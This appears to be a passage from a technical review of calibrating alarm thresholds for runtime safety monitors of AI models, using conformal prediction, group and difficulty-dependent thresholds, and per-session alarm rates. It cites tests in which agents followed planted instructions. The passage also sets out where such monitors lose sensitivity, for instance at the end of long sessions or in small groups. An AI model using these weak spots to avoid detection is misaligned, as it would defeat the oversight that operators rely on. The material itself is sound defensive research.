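Salem and colleagues also tested a plain Mondrian rule with one threshold per domain. On ARC, its results were identical to those of the global threshold. ARC has only one domain, so both rules calibrate on the same questions, and the matching results are not evidence against grouping.

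A more informative test used a different mix of questions from the calibration set, which had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions. Half of the test questions were hard and only 17% were easy. With the global threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, but without the rest of the tree, it did so in 0%, 0% and 11% of trials. The paper's introduction describes the 47% as a per-group figure, but the experiment measured the overall error rate on the shifted mix. The global threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials when a different model's scores defined difficulty.

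However, the tree's advantage mostly disappears when it is compared with a single threshold that answers the same share of questions. Salem and colleagues tuned such a threshold and measured how often the worst-off difficulty group exceeded the limit. For Qwen, this happened in 1.0% of trials with either method. For Llama, it happened in 2.0% with the single threshold and 2.2% with the tree. When the mix shifted toward hard questions, only Gemma showed a clear difference, with 8.6% for the single threshold and 5.4% for the tree. The ordinary global threshold answered far more questions, and its worst group exceeded the limit in 70% to 96% of trials. Most of the tree's safety therefore came from answering fewer questions. The difficulty groups came from the same score that the thresholds apply to, which may partly explain why the tree and the matched single threshold had similar results.

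Salem and colleagues reply that an operator wouldn't know how strict to make the single threshold without running the tree first. That is true of the matched threshold they tested. But an operator could instead choose a single threshold that keeps the worst group within the limit, as Gao suggests for false alarms. Salem and colleagues didn't test this option.

Results were weak on MMLU-Pro, a harder test. Qwen and Gemma got more than 56% of the questions wrong, and almost no answers could meet a 10% limit. Llama answered 9.1% of questions with the global threshold and 2.7% with the tree, and its worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 points.

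### How many harmless cases each group needs

The main objection to separate thresholds is that each one needs its own calibration data. The minimum follows from a short argument. Suppose a group has n independent harmless cases, and the operator wants a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ. The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the highest harmless score. Call t* the score that exactly a share α of the group's harmless cases exceed. The threshold is too low only if all n calibration scores fall below t*. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance of this is

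(1 − α)ⁿ

It must be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − α) is negative, gives

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derive the same minimum. Neyman–Pearson classification minimises misses while capping false alarms, which is the usual aim of a runtime monitor. To show why the extra caution is worthwhile, Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and in each chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless sample. Only about half of these thresholds had a true false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

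The rank rule, whose guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, needs just 99 cases for a 1% limit. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) shows that no rule of the same kind can work with fewer. Suppose a group has 50 harmless cases, and a rule uses them to set a finite threshold for a 1% limit. Add another harmless case that scores above the threshold, and shuffle all 51. The added case has a 1 in 51 chance of being the one tested while the other 50 set the threshold, and it then sets off a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is therefore at least about 2%, which is above the limit. The only way to guarantee the limit is never to raise an alarm in that group. The proof covers fixed rules that ignore the order of the calibration cases and use only the group's own data, so it does not rule out methods that draw on other groups.

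Even with a separate guarantee for each group, there is a good chance that at least one group exceeds the limit. If 20 independent groups each have a 95% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, the operator can apply the Bonferroni correction and allow each group a δ of 0.25%. Because 0.0025 is 0.05 squared, its logarithm is twice as large, so the data requirement doubles.

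| False-alarm limit | Cases per group, 95% confidence in each | Total for 20 groups | Cases per group, 95% confidence in all 20 | Total for 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 117 | 2,340 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 597 | 11,940 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 | 5,989 | 119,780 |

The totals assume an equal number of conversations in every group. If a group makes up one conversation in a thousand, an operator who samples traffic at random needs about three million conversations to find 2,995 from that group.

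These minimums also produce very high thresholds. With 299 cases and a 1% limit, the threshold is the highest score among the harmless cases, and the false-alarm rate averages 1 in 300. That is only a third of the limit, and the operator misses harmful cases that a lower threshold would catch.

For a company with a popular chatbot, 120,000 conversations is not many, but establishing that they are harmless is harder. If the operator calibrates on unlabelled traffic, each threshold limits the share of all cases that set off alarms, and harmful cases count toward that limit. In a group where 1% of messages are harmful, a monitor that flags at most 0.1% of messages can detect at most a tenth of the harmful ones. Calibrating on pooled traffic has the same problem, but with separate thresholds it is worst in the groups where misuse is most concentrated. Labelling only the highest-scoring cases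 in each group would remove much of the error.

Tests of AI agents often have far less data. One of Gao's settings has only 23 harmless cases, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit. In another setting, several groups of tasks were too small to calibrate separately, so Gao reports results by group but claims no guarantee for individual groups. The same minimum applies to harmful cases when the limit is on misses, as *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) shows for classifiers that can leave a case undecided. With 20 groups and a 5% limit, the operator would need at least 1,180 harmful examples, 59 in each group.

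### Getting by with less data

An operator can merge groups whose scores have similar distributions. Ding and colleagues use part of the calibration data to describe each class by several quantiles of its scores, then cluster classes with similar quantiles. They use the rest of the data to set one threshold per cluster. Classes with too few examples to cluster get the pooled threshold.

The table shows how many percentage points ImageNet classes were, on average, from the 90% target. The score was one minus the probability the classifier gave the label.

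| Average calibration images per class | One pooled threshold | Separate thresholds | Clustered thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With ten images per class, separate thresholds performed worse than a pooled one, although only separate thresholds provide a guarantee for each class. That guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so a class with ten calibration images still has an 11% chance of an error rate above 20%, twice the target. Ding and colleagues recommend clustering classes at around 20 to 75 examples per class and consider separate thresholds a good choice once the rarest class has about 100.

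Those numbers apply to a 10% error rate. At 1%, a group needs roughly ten times as many cases to have the same number in the tail, so separate thresholds would probably catch up nearer 750 cases than 75. Clustering also becomes riskier at low rates. Ding and colleagues prove that a class's error rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target rate and ε is the largest gap between the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a cluster. A gap of two percentage points raises this limit only from 10% to 12% at a 10% target, but triples it at a 1% target. Their clustering step also has a minimum class size, and at a 0.1% target it would give the pooled threshold to every class with fewer than 999 clustering examples. An operator with smaller groups would have to cluster them by lower quantiles and hope that groups with similar middling scores also have similar extreme ones.

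When a group is too small, Salem and colleagues use the threshold of its parent group, which avoids having to discover which groups are alike. For example, a small group of organic chemistry questions could use the threshold for all chemistry questions. The more closely the parent resembles the child, the better this works. When they raised the minimum group size to 200, the difficulty groups on ARC fell below it, and Qwen went back to answering 83% of questions, with violations in 5.4% of trials.

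The Bonferroni correction is part of the reason the tree answers fewer questions, and its effect grows with the number of groups. On ARC, with five groups, Qwen had no violations with or without the correction, and dropping it raised the share of questions answered from 47.8% to 58.4%. On MMLU-Pro, with many more groups, dropping it raised violations from 0.6% to 14.0%, although the model answered fewer than 2% of questions either way. Salem and colleagues suggest less conservative corrections that might let the model answer more questions.

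Groups also overlap, since a request can be hard, in French and from a new user at once. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations, and calibrating a threshold for each at a 1% limit would take more than 300,000 harmless cases, even if the cases were evenly spread. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each original group alone and combine the results. For a monitor, this means raising an alarm only if the score exceeds the thresholds of all the groups the case belongs to. If the threshold is 3.33 for hard requests and 2.90 for French ones, a hard request in French raises an alarm only if its score is above 3.33. Every group's false-alarm rate stays within its limit, because a higher threshold can only remove alarms, but the monitor also misses more. Aldirawi and Guo also tried calibrating the combined rule directly, and neither approach was always better. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*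 (2025) extends the method to partial membership, which is useful when the operator can only estimate, for example, a 70% chance that a user is a professional.

Uneven group sizes also make separate thresholds less stable. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), groups had between 32 and 355 calibration cases, and these differences in size contributed to the variation among their thresholds. An operator can borrow strength from the full dataset by moving each group's threshold part of the way towards the pooled one, and moving small groups further. A simple version of the idea is

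threshold = w × (group threshold) + (1 − w) × (pooled threshold), with w = n_g / (n_g + m)

where the operator chooses m. If m is 100, a group with 100 cases gets a threshold halfway between its own and the pooled one. For hard cases in the running example, that is halfway between 3.33 and 2.77, or 3.05. It flags 2.0% of harmless hard cases, compared with 3.9% under the fixed threshold and 1% under separate thresholds. The group no longer has an exact guarantee, but its threshold depends less on a few extreme scores.

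## The case for a threshold that varies continuously with difficulty

Setting a separate threshold for each group treats every case in the group alike, although most groups contain a range of difficulty. Difficulty here means how hard an input is for the monitor to judge, except where stated otherwise. Suppose the hard group in the running example has two halves, whose harmless cases score 0.5 and 1.5 on average. A threshold of about 3.58 gives the whole group a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the rate is 0.1% in the first half and 1.9% in the second. The operator could split the group again, but each new group needs its own calibration data. Alternatively, the operator could make the threshold a smooth function of difficulty, so that every calibration case also helps set the threshold for slightly easier or harder cases.

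### Scores relative to what is normal

Contextual anomaly detection rests on the same idea. It looks for values that are unusual for their circumstances, such as a temperature of 30°C in January, which would be ordinary in July. According to *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021), early work mostly used time or place as the context, and a general method for other kinds of context followed in 2007. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) divides the features of each case into context and content. Using a single cutoff for all cases means assuming that their contexts are alike. If they aren't, the differences add noise to the boundary between normal and anomalous cases.

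*Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection* (Bindini, Perini and colleagues, 2025) adds the condition that the context affects what counts as normal but must not itself be a sign of an anomaly. This condition may not hold for an AI monitor. If hard chemistry questions are more often harmful than easy ones, then difficulty is evidence of harm, and a score that is purely relative to difficulty ignores that evidence.

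Each of the three common ways to make a score relative is equivalent to moving the threshold on the raw score s. In the table, x is the known features of the input, m(x) is the average score of harmless cases with those features, v(x) is the standard deviation of those scores, and c is a constant.

| The monitor raises an alarm when | Equivalent threshold on s |
|---|---|
| s − m(x) > c | m(x) + c |
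| (s − m(x)) / v(x) > c | m(x) + c × v(x) |
| at most a share α of harmless cases like x score s or higher | the (1 − α) quantile of harmless scores at x |

Suppose difficulty d runs from 0 to 1, and harmless scores at difficulty d are normally distributed with mean d and standard deviation 1. If we subtract the mean from each score, a 1% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of 2.33 + d on the original score, which matches the earlier thresholds of 2.33 for easy cases and 3.33 for hard ones. But if the standard deviation at d = 1 is 1.5, the same threshold flags 6% of the harmless cases there. Also dividing by the standard deviation restores the 1% rate by raising the threshold at d = 1 to about 4.5.

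Knowing the correct mean and spread isn't always enough to set the right threshold. An exponential distribution can have a mean and standard deviation of 1, like the hard cases in the running example, but its right tail is longer. A threshold of 3.33 would flag 3.6% of cases drawn from it. The third method, a conditional p-value, also accounts for the distribution's shape, but it requires an estimate of the tail at every level of difficulty.

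Bindini and colleagues predict both the mean and the spread, and put an interval around the resulting score to show how reliable it is. *Flow-CAD* (2026) learns the whole distribution of content given context without assuming a simple shape. It had the best average rank against 13 competitors on 20 tabular datasets. Such methods still perform poorly on inputs in rare contexts, because there are few similar cases to define what is normal.

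### Fitting the threshold directly

Quantile regression skips the mean and the spread and fits the threshold itself. Ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which leads to an estimate of the average. Quantile regression minimises the pinball loss. For a harmless score s and a threshold q, the loss is

(1 − α) × (s − q) if s is above q, and α × (q − s) otherwise

With α = 1%, a score above the threshold is penalized 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. Raising the threshold slightly increases the total loss by α times the rise for every case below it and reduces the loss by 1 − α times the rise for every case above it. The two effects balance when a share α of the cases lie above the threshold, which is the operator's target false-alarm rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that almost any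 model can learn quantiles this way, since only the loss function has to change.

Here is a tiny fit with α = 25% and nine harmless cases:

- At difficulty 0, the scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.
- At difficulty 1, they are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6.
- At difficulty 2, they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5.

The best constant threshold is 0.4, with a total loss of 0.475. It flags two cases, including the 0.5 at difficulty 2, which isn't far from the other scores at that difficulty. The best straight line is 0.3 + 0.1 × difficulty. Only one case, the 0.6, is above the line. It is 0.2 above, which adds 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 to the loss. The distances of the cases below the line sum to 0.9, which adds 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the total loss is 0.375. The line doesn't flag the 0.5, but it would flag an easy case scoring 0.35, which the constant threshold would miss.

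But these nine cases determined the line, which passes exactly through two of them. A more flexible curve could pass through the highest score at each difficulty and flag none of the nine, though a new harmless case might easily land above it. The rank rule works because it treats the new case and the old ones alike, which fitting a curve to the old cases alone does not do.

In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) used fitted quantiles to build ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Across 11 datasets, the ranges built with neural networks contained it 88.51% of the time on average. They cite other work with a 95% target, in which the ranges contained the true value anywhere from 95% to well below 50% of the time, depending on how the researchers had tuned the network.

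### A correction that shifts the whole curve

Romano and colleagues repair this with a second set of data. For a monitor, the one-sided version of their method has three steps:

1. Fit the threshold curve q(x) on one set of harmless cases.
2. For each of n fresh harmless cases, compute the excess e = s − q(x), which is negative if the score is below the curve.
3. Apply the rank rule to the excesses, and add the resulting number to the whole curve.

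With the line above and 19 fresh cases, k is ⌈20 × 0.75⌉ = 15. If the 15th lowest excess is 0.06, the final threshold is 0.36 + 0.1 × difficulty. If that excess is negative, the final threshold is lower than the original line.

The curve was fitted without the fresh cases or the new case, so their excesses are exchangeable. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α, however bad the fit, and at least α − 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. In the experiments, the correction brought the neural networks' coverage to 90.05%. The corrected ranges averaged 1.40 in length, compared with 2.16 for ranges of constant width. In monitoring, a shorter range corresponds to a threshold closer to the ordinary scores, so fewer harmful cases can fall below it.

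Dividing by a predicted spread gave an average length of 1.81, between the two. Romano and colleagues explain that this method learns the spread from errors on its own training data, which are too small. If a neural network fits its training data almost perfectly, those errors are near zero and are a poor guide to the size of errors on new cases. Estimating a spread can also give worse results when the true spread is constant.

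The guarantee is still only marginal, meaning that it limits the false-alarm rate averaged over all harmless cases, not the rate at each difficulty. The correction shifts the whole curve by the same amount, so it can't fix a curve that is too low for hard cases and too high for easy ones. The curve's shape must come from the first fit, and few cases determine that shape when the false-alarm rate is low. With a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 harmless cases, only about ten scores should lie above the curve.

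### Why no threshold can be right for every input

Vovk's result about guarantees for every possible input also applies to continuous thresholds. The proof builds on *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) and, when restated for monitors, compares two worlds.

Suppose a monitor calibrated on 10,000 harmless cases is claimed to have a false-alarm rate of at most 1% at every input, for any distribution of traffic. Suppose also that, for inputs in some region, it would flag a score of 0.95 under 5% of the calibration sets it might have drawn. We can shrink that region until it contains only one harmless case in a million. A second world could then be identical to the first except that every harmless case in the region scores 0.95.

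A calibration set has only about a 1% chance of including any case from the region, so it rarely provides evidence of which world the monitor is in. In the second world, the monitor must therefore still flag a score of 0.95 there for at least about 4% of calibration sets, which breaks the 1% limit on false alarms because harmless cases get that score. For its claim to hold in both worlds, the monitor must flag every score at most 1% of the time, including scores that only harmful cases would get in the first world.

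The argument fails if an exact input has a real chance of recurring, because the operator can then calibrate on repeats of it. It also fails if scores can't change abruptly within a tiny region. Lei and Wasserman show that when the distribution varies smoothly, thresholds set within small neighbourhoods can approach the ideal as the data grow. An operator who fits a smooth curve relies on a similar assumption, usually without a way to check it everywhere.

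One compromise is to ignore very small regions. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) asked for an error rate of at most α within every possible subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A trivial way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to α × δ, because even if all the errors fell in one subgroup of size δ, its error rate would be at most α. With this method, a 5% limit in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population requires an overall rate of 0.5%.

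Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do much better. In the running example, a 1% limit for every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of harmless traffic requires an overall false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which would raise the fixed threshold from 2.77 to about 4.31. If harmful cases score three units higher than harmless ones, as assumed earlier, the monitor would detect about 10% of harmful easy cases and 38% of hard ones, down from 59% and 89%.

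The compromise becomes useful when the guarantee covers a restricted family of subgroups, such as all inputs within some distance of a given input, and the family is simple relative to the amount of data. This is easy to satisfy when difficulty is a single number. But if an operator has 2,000 calibration cases and describes each input by 4,096 numbers, as a language model's internal representation might, Barber and colleagues' result for exchangeable data implies that a guarantee over all such neighbourhoods is no better than the trivial one.

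### A guarantee over chosen features

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a more flexible compromise by rewriting the impossible guarantee. Let A be 1 if a harmless case sets off an alarm and 0 if it doesn't. The false-alarm rate is exactly α at every x if and only if

E[f(x) × (A − α)] = 0 for every function f

Here E is the average over harmless cases and calibration sets. Each f acts as a set of weights on the inputs, and the equation requires the weighted false-alarm rate to be α. Gibbs and colleagues require this only for functions in a class that the operator chooses, not for every function.

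If the class contains only constants, the result is the ordinary marginal guarantee. Adding a function that is 1 inside a group and 0 outside gives a guarantee for that group, and the groups may overlap. The class can also contain smooth functions of difficulty, such as a + b × d. Non-negative functions in the class can also represent changes in the traffic. For example, when hard cases in the running example grew from 20% to 40% of traffic, the weight of each easy case was multiplied by 0.75 and the weight of each hard case by 2. If the class includes these weights, the guarantee also holds after that change.

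With a small class of functions, false-alarm rates at some difficulties can still be far from the intended rate. Suppose the intended rate is 1%, and a quarter of harmless cases have difficulty 0, half have 0.5 and a quarter have 1, with false-alarm rates of 0%, 2% and 0%. The average rate is 1% whether or not it is weighted by difficulty, so the class a + b × d allows this pattern, even though cases of medium difficulty have twice the intended rate. Adding d² to the class would rule it out.

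Gibbs and colleagues set the threshold with quantile regression but include the new case in the fit. Its harmless score is unknown, so the method tries possible values. The fit then treats the new case the same way as the calibration cases, which restores the symmetry lost in the uncorrected fit. In a simulation with overlapping groups, uncorrected quantile regression could fall far short of its target even with fairly large samples, while their method met it.

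The exact guarantee can be expensive at low false-alarm rates. For a family of groups, the basic version keeps each group's rate at or below α, but the rate may fall below α by as much as

(number of groups) / ((n + 1) × the group's share of traffic)

With 20 groups of equal size and 10,000 harmless cases, the formula gives four percentage points, so at a 1% limit it doesn't rule out a threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm. A randomised version of the method hits α exactly, but it sometimes treats identical cases differently. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the operator also has to know in advance which changes in traffic to guard against. For very flexible classes, Gibbs and colleagues can't guarantee α, but they can estimate the method's actual error rate.

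An operator may also let the promised error rate vary with the input. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, did this for a system that removes doubtful claims from medical answers. For a question about the shingles vaccine, promising a 90% chance that no false claim remained required deleting nearly the whole answer, while promising 63% allowed almost all of it to stay. The promised levels varied between 50% and 85%, and answers with a promise of 70% to 80%, for example, were free of false claims about that often. An operator could similarly accept a 3% false-alarm rate on hard chemistry questions and 0.5% on cooking questions, provided that the actual rates matched the promised ones.

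### Conditional Factuality Control

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) contains the most direct test of a difficulty-dependent threshold on language models. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), builds on that of Gibbs and colleagues. CFC selects correct answers and is not a safety monitor. A model writes several answers to a question, a verifier scores each from 0 to 1, with higher scores being more suspicious, and CFC keeps the answers that score at or below a threshold.

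Rejecting a correct answer corresponds to a false alarm, but CFC counts errors per question. An error occurs when no correct answer gets through, either because CFC rejected them all or because the model never wrote one. Each calibration question therefore has one success score S, the lowest suspicion score among its correct answers. At least one correct answer gets through exactly when the threshold is at least S. Ye and colleagues call the share of questions with at least one correct answer let through coverage, so a coverage target of 90% allows errors on 10% of questions.

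For the maths questions in the experiments, difficulty T is the verifier's average score over the candidate answers, so it reflects both how often the model is wrong and how much the verifier doubts it. CFC sets the threshold for a new question as follows:

1. Describe each question by the features 1, T and T².
2. Guess a success score s for the new question, and add the question to the N calibration questions with that score.
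3. Fit a quantile regression to all N + 1 questions. Call the fitted threshold for the new question g(s).
4. Use the highest s between 0 and 1 for which s ≤ g(s).

The last step, the fixed-point rule, finds the highest guess that does not exceed the threshold calculated with that guess included. The software can find it without refitting the regression for every possible guess. If the only feature is the constant 1, the result is the ordinary rank rule.

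In the earlier example with nine cases, the uncorrected line gave thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at difficulties 0, 1 and 2. With the same two features, a constant and difficulty, the fixed-point rule gives 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9. At difficulty 1, a high guess for the new case doesn't move the line. At either end, the new case has more leverage, so a high guess pulls the line up. At difficulty 2, the line keeps rising with the guess until the guess reaches 0.9. The correction is this large only because there are so few cases, but it shows that an exact guarantee raises the threshold mainly for unusual inputs.

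The proof relies on the fit being optimal, which means that adding a small multiple of a non-negative function f to the fitted curve can't reduce the loss. The f-weighted share of the N + 1 questions with scores on or below the curve must therefore be at least 1 − α. The new question is exchangeable with the others, so its f-weighted chance of scoring on or below the curve, averaged over all draws, is also at least 1 − α. Whenever a success score is on or below the curve, the fixed-point threshold is at least as high as that score, so the threshold preserves the guarantee.

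Ye and colleagues also offer a stricter variant, CFC-PAC, which lowers α slightly so that the coverage target holds with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. This assurance is weaker than it sounds because it covers only the average over all questions, not each level of difficulty, and because the proof applies the exact guarantee to a regularised regression, for which it holds only approximately. The synthetic tests also used δ = 0.90, which gives a confidence of 10% under the theorem.

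### Whether moving the threshold saves answers

Ye and colleagues argue that a difficulty-dependent threshold can also keep fewer answers on average than a fixed one with the same coverage. Their result makes four assumptions:

- At each difficulty, success scores have a continuous distribution with no gaps between 0 and 1.
- At any given threshold, harder questions have lower coverage.
- Each further point of coverage means keeping at least as many extra answers as the last one did.
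- At the same coverage, a further point means keeping no more extra answers on a hard question than on an easy one.

The argument depends most on the last assumption. Suppose a fixed threshold covers 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Moving both to 90% gives up eight points on easy questions and gains eight on hard ones. This saves answers if the points given up required more answers than the points gained. The result applies to an ideal threshold. It applies to CFC only in the limit of unlimited data, and only if CFC's threshold converges to the ideal one everywhere.

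In Ye and colleagues' synthetic data, CFC didn't always keep fewer answers than the fixed threshold. At an error target of 10%, CFC kept 15.53 answers per question on average, compared with 16.71 for the fixed threshold. But at all seven higher targets tested, from 15% to 45%, the fixed threshold kept fewer. At 45% it kept 3.32, compared with 4.83 for CFC. The assumptions probably don't hold for this data, and at the higher targets CFC covered hard questions better but kept more answers on average.

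### What the experiments found

The synthetic test used 10,000 calibration questions, 10,000 test questions and 50 candidate answers per question. The real data included GSM8K (grade-school maths problems) and TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions), both answered by Llama-3-8B. The table compares a fixed threshold, an uncorrected threshold learned from difficulty, and CFC. The synthetic questions are split by difficulty into ten equal groups, the maths problems into five equal groups, and the TriviaQA questions into two difficulty classes.

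| Data and coverage target | Worst group, fixed | Worst group, learned | Worst group, CFC | Overall, CFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 90% | 57.4% | 84.3% | 88.7% | 90.3% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 79.85% | 88.48% | 88.48% | 94.82% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 65.4% | 76.2% |

In the synthetic data, the fixed threshold met its overall target but failed on 42.6% of the questions in its worst group. Letting the threshold depend on difficulty raised worst-group coverage by 27 points, and the correction added another four. Those four points are more than expected with 10,000 calibration questions, because adding one question should barely change the fit. The learned threshold and CFC may therefore have differed in some other way, such as their features.

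On GSM8K, the correction made no difference to worst-group coverage. The advantage over a fixed threshold was still large and grew at lower targets. With a target of 85%, the fixed threshold covered 27.7% of the worst fifth of problems, while the learned threshold covered 79.1% and CFC 79.6%. However, Ye and colleagues formed these groups using the same difficulty measure that set the threshold, so the test doesn't show how evenly CFC covers questions that are hard in other ways.

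A much simpler rule also did well on GSM8K: keeping only the top-ranked answer to each problem gave 96.4% coverage overall and 86.5% in the worst fifth. CFC kept 2.35 answers per problem on average, and its coverage was two points higher in the worst fifth but slightly lower overall. A safety monitor usually can't use the top-ranked rule, because it receives only one reply and has no alternatives to rank it against.

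On TriviaQA, CFC undershot its overall coverage target at all six levels tested, by 3.8 points at the 80% target and 0.1 at the 55% target. The uncorrected threshold also had better worst-group coverage at every level. The likely cause is that this version of CFC shortens its list of answers by cutting it off after the best accepted one, which can lose a correct answer further down. The guarantee doesn't cover this step. Without the cut, coverage at the 80% target was 79.6% overall and 76.3% in the worst group, the same as for the uncorrected threshold. A test on photo captions had a similar result, with CFC at 95.8% overall against a target of 97%.

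On TriviaQA, too, Ye and colleagues got their best results without a continuous threshold. They separated roughly the hardest 7.5% of questions from the rest, using the verifier's scores and how much the model's answers disagreed. At a 70% target, this gave 62.8% coverage in the worst group, compared with 49.3% for a fixed threshold and 45.1% for one that varied smoothly with disagreement alone. A threshold that adjusts to a poor measure of difficulty can therefore give the worst group lower coverage than a fixed one.

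## Thresholds that change as a session gets longer

Session length is easier to measure than difficulty, because the monitor only has to count the steps so far. Length matters even when every step is equally easy to judge, since each extra step gives a harmless session another chance to cross the threshold.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a harmless session has n steps, and each step sets off an alarm with probability p. If the steps are independent, the whole session passes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The false-alarm rate per session is therefore

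R = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, as Gao calculates, R is 22.6% for 5 steps, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

Steps in a real session are rarely independent. A harmless conversation about malware may look suspicious from beginning to end, while one about cooking never does. Without any assumption about how the steps are related, all we know is that

p ≤ R ≤ min(1, n × p)

The alarm rate per session, R, equals the rate per step, p, if the sessions that trip the monitor at one step trip it at every step, and equals n × p if no session trips it more than once in n steps. With ten steps and a 5% rate per step, R could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so even a perfect measurement of p doesn't determine R.

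To keep R constant, the operator has to raise the threshold as sessions get longer. The table assumes that harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution and that steps are independent. The last column gives the chance of catching a single harmful step whose score has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Steps per session | Threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate per session | Chance of catching the harmful step |
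|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 75% |
| 20 | 3.29 | 39% |
| 100 | 3.72 | 24% |

If sessions have no maximum length, no constant threshold is high enough to keep R at or below α. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm over 1,000 independent steps. The operator could instead raise the threshold over time, so that step t has a false-alarm rate of α / (t × (t + 1)). These rates add up to at most α however long the session runs, so the upper bound above guarantees R ≤ α even if the steps are not independent. For α = 5%, the threshold would rise from 1.96 at the first step to 3.32 at the tenth and 4.42 at the hundredth, making the monitor steadily less sensitive.

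### Why the alarm unit comes first

An operator has to choose the unit for counting alarms before choosing a threshold, because a 5% alarm rate per step requires a different threshold from a 5% rate per session. The natural unit is whatever an alarm interrupts or sends to a reviewer. Alfano and colleagues, for example, counted alarms per session on coding traffic.

The unit also determines how much calibration data there is. In one of his settings, Gao had 100 calibration cases with at least one harmless attempt. Repeated attempts at the same case don't add to that number, because they are not independent.

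A single unit can contain both harmless and harmful behaviour. Gao's test on planted instructions had 82 cases of up to ten attempts each, and in 31 of them the agent followed the instructions on only some attempts. For each of these mixed cases, Gao therefore counts the maximum score over the harmless attempts towards false alarms and the maximum over the harmful attempts towards detections. When he tried versions that counted single attempts instead, the results varied sharply, and only four of these versions had a finite threshold for a 5% budget. Someone who chose the unit after seeing these results could choose one that made the results look better.

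If the operator halts the agent at the first alarm, the later attempts never happen, so a calibration on complete sets of ten attempts no longer applies. Gao says that such a policy needs its own calibration.

### One threshold on the highest score

The simplest remedy, used by Schirmer and colleagues, is to apply the rank rule to the highest score from each of n harmless sessions. The steps within a session can depend on each other in any way, because only whole sessions have to be exchangeable.

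*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this threshold as simple but conservative. Without ties, its average false-alarm rate is within 1/(n + 1) of the target, so little of the false-alarm budget goes unused. But it can reduce detection when harmless scores are usually high in the middle of a session and low at the end. The threshold has to be above the mid-session peak, so a clearly abnormal score at the end may fall below it.

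The guarantee also depends on session length. If a threshold gives a 5% false-alarm rate on the calibration sessions and new sessions are twice as long, the rate rises to 9.75%, assuming independent steps. Even when the mix of lengths stays the same, long sessions get most of the false alarms. If half of the harmless sessions have 5 steps and half have 50, a 5% rate overall means about 1% for the short ones and 9% for the long ones.

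No threshold that changes over time can reverse this imbalance if long and short sessions start out alike. At step 5, for example, the monitor has no information about whether the session is about to end, so long and short sessions have had the same number of false alarms on average by then, and only the long ones can have more.

### A band that moves with time

Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. It still limits the false-alarm rate for the whole session. The version in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* works as follows:

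1. Make all harmless calibration sessions equally long by repeating the last score of the shorter ones. Put 30% of the sessions in one set and 70% in another.
2. In the smaller set, compute the average score μ_t at each step t.
3. In the same set, leave out roughly the share α of sessions that stray furthest from the average. The spread σ_t is the largest remaining distance from the average at step t.
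4. For each session in the larger set, compute D, the highest value of (s_t − μ_t) / σ_t over all steps.
5. Apply the rank rule to these values of D. If it gives h, the threshold at step t is μ_t + h × σ_t.

Suppose the averages over three steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spreads are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05. A harmless session that scores 0.15, 0.45 and 0.22 is 1, 1.5 and 0.4 spreads above average, so its D is 1.5. If h is 2, the thresholds are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30. If every harmless session has both its highest score and its largest deviation at the second step, the constant threshold would be 0.50 at every step. A failing session with scores of 0.12, 0.35 and 0.40 would then set off an alarm under the band but not under the constant threshold.

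As with the corrected quantile curve, the guarantee comes from the second set of sessions, which was not used to draw the curves. *Foresight* (2026) gives formulas that use the same calibration sessions for the curves and for h. This makes calibration sessions look slightly more typical than new ones, although the effect shrinks with more sessions. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) keeps the two sets apart and applies the band to the highest score so far instead of the current score. It explains that the trimming in step 3 makes the width reflect the bulk of the sessions and not the outliers.

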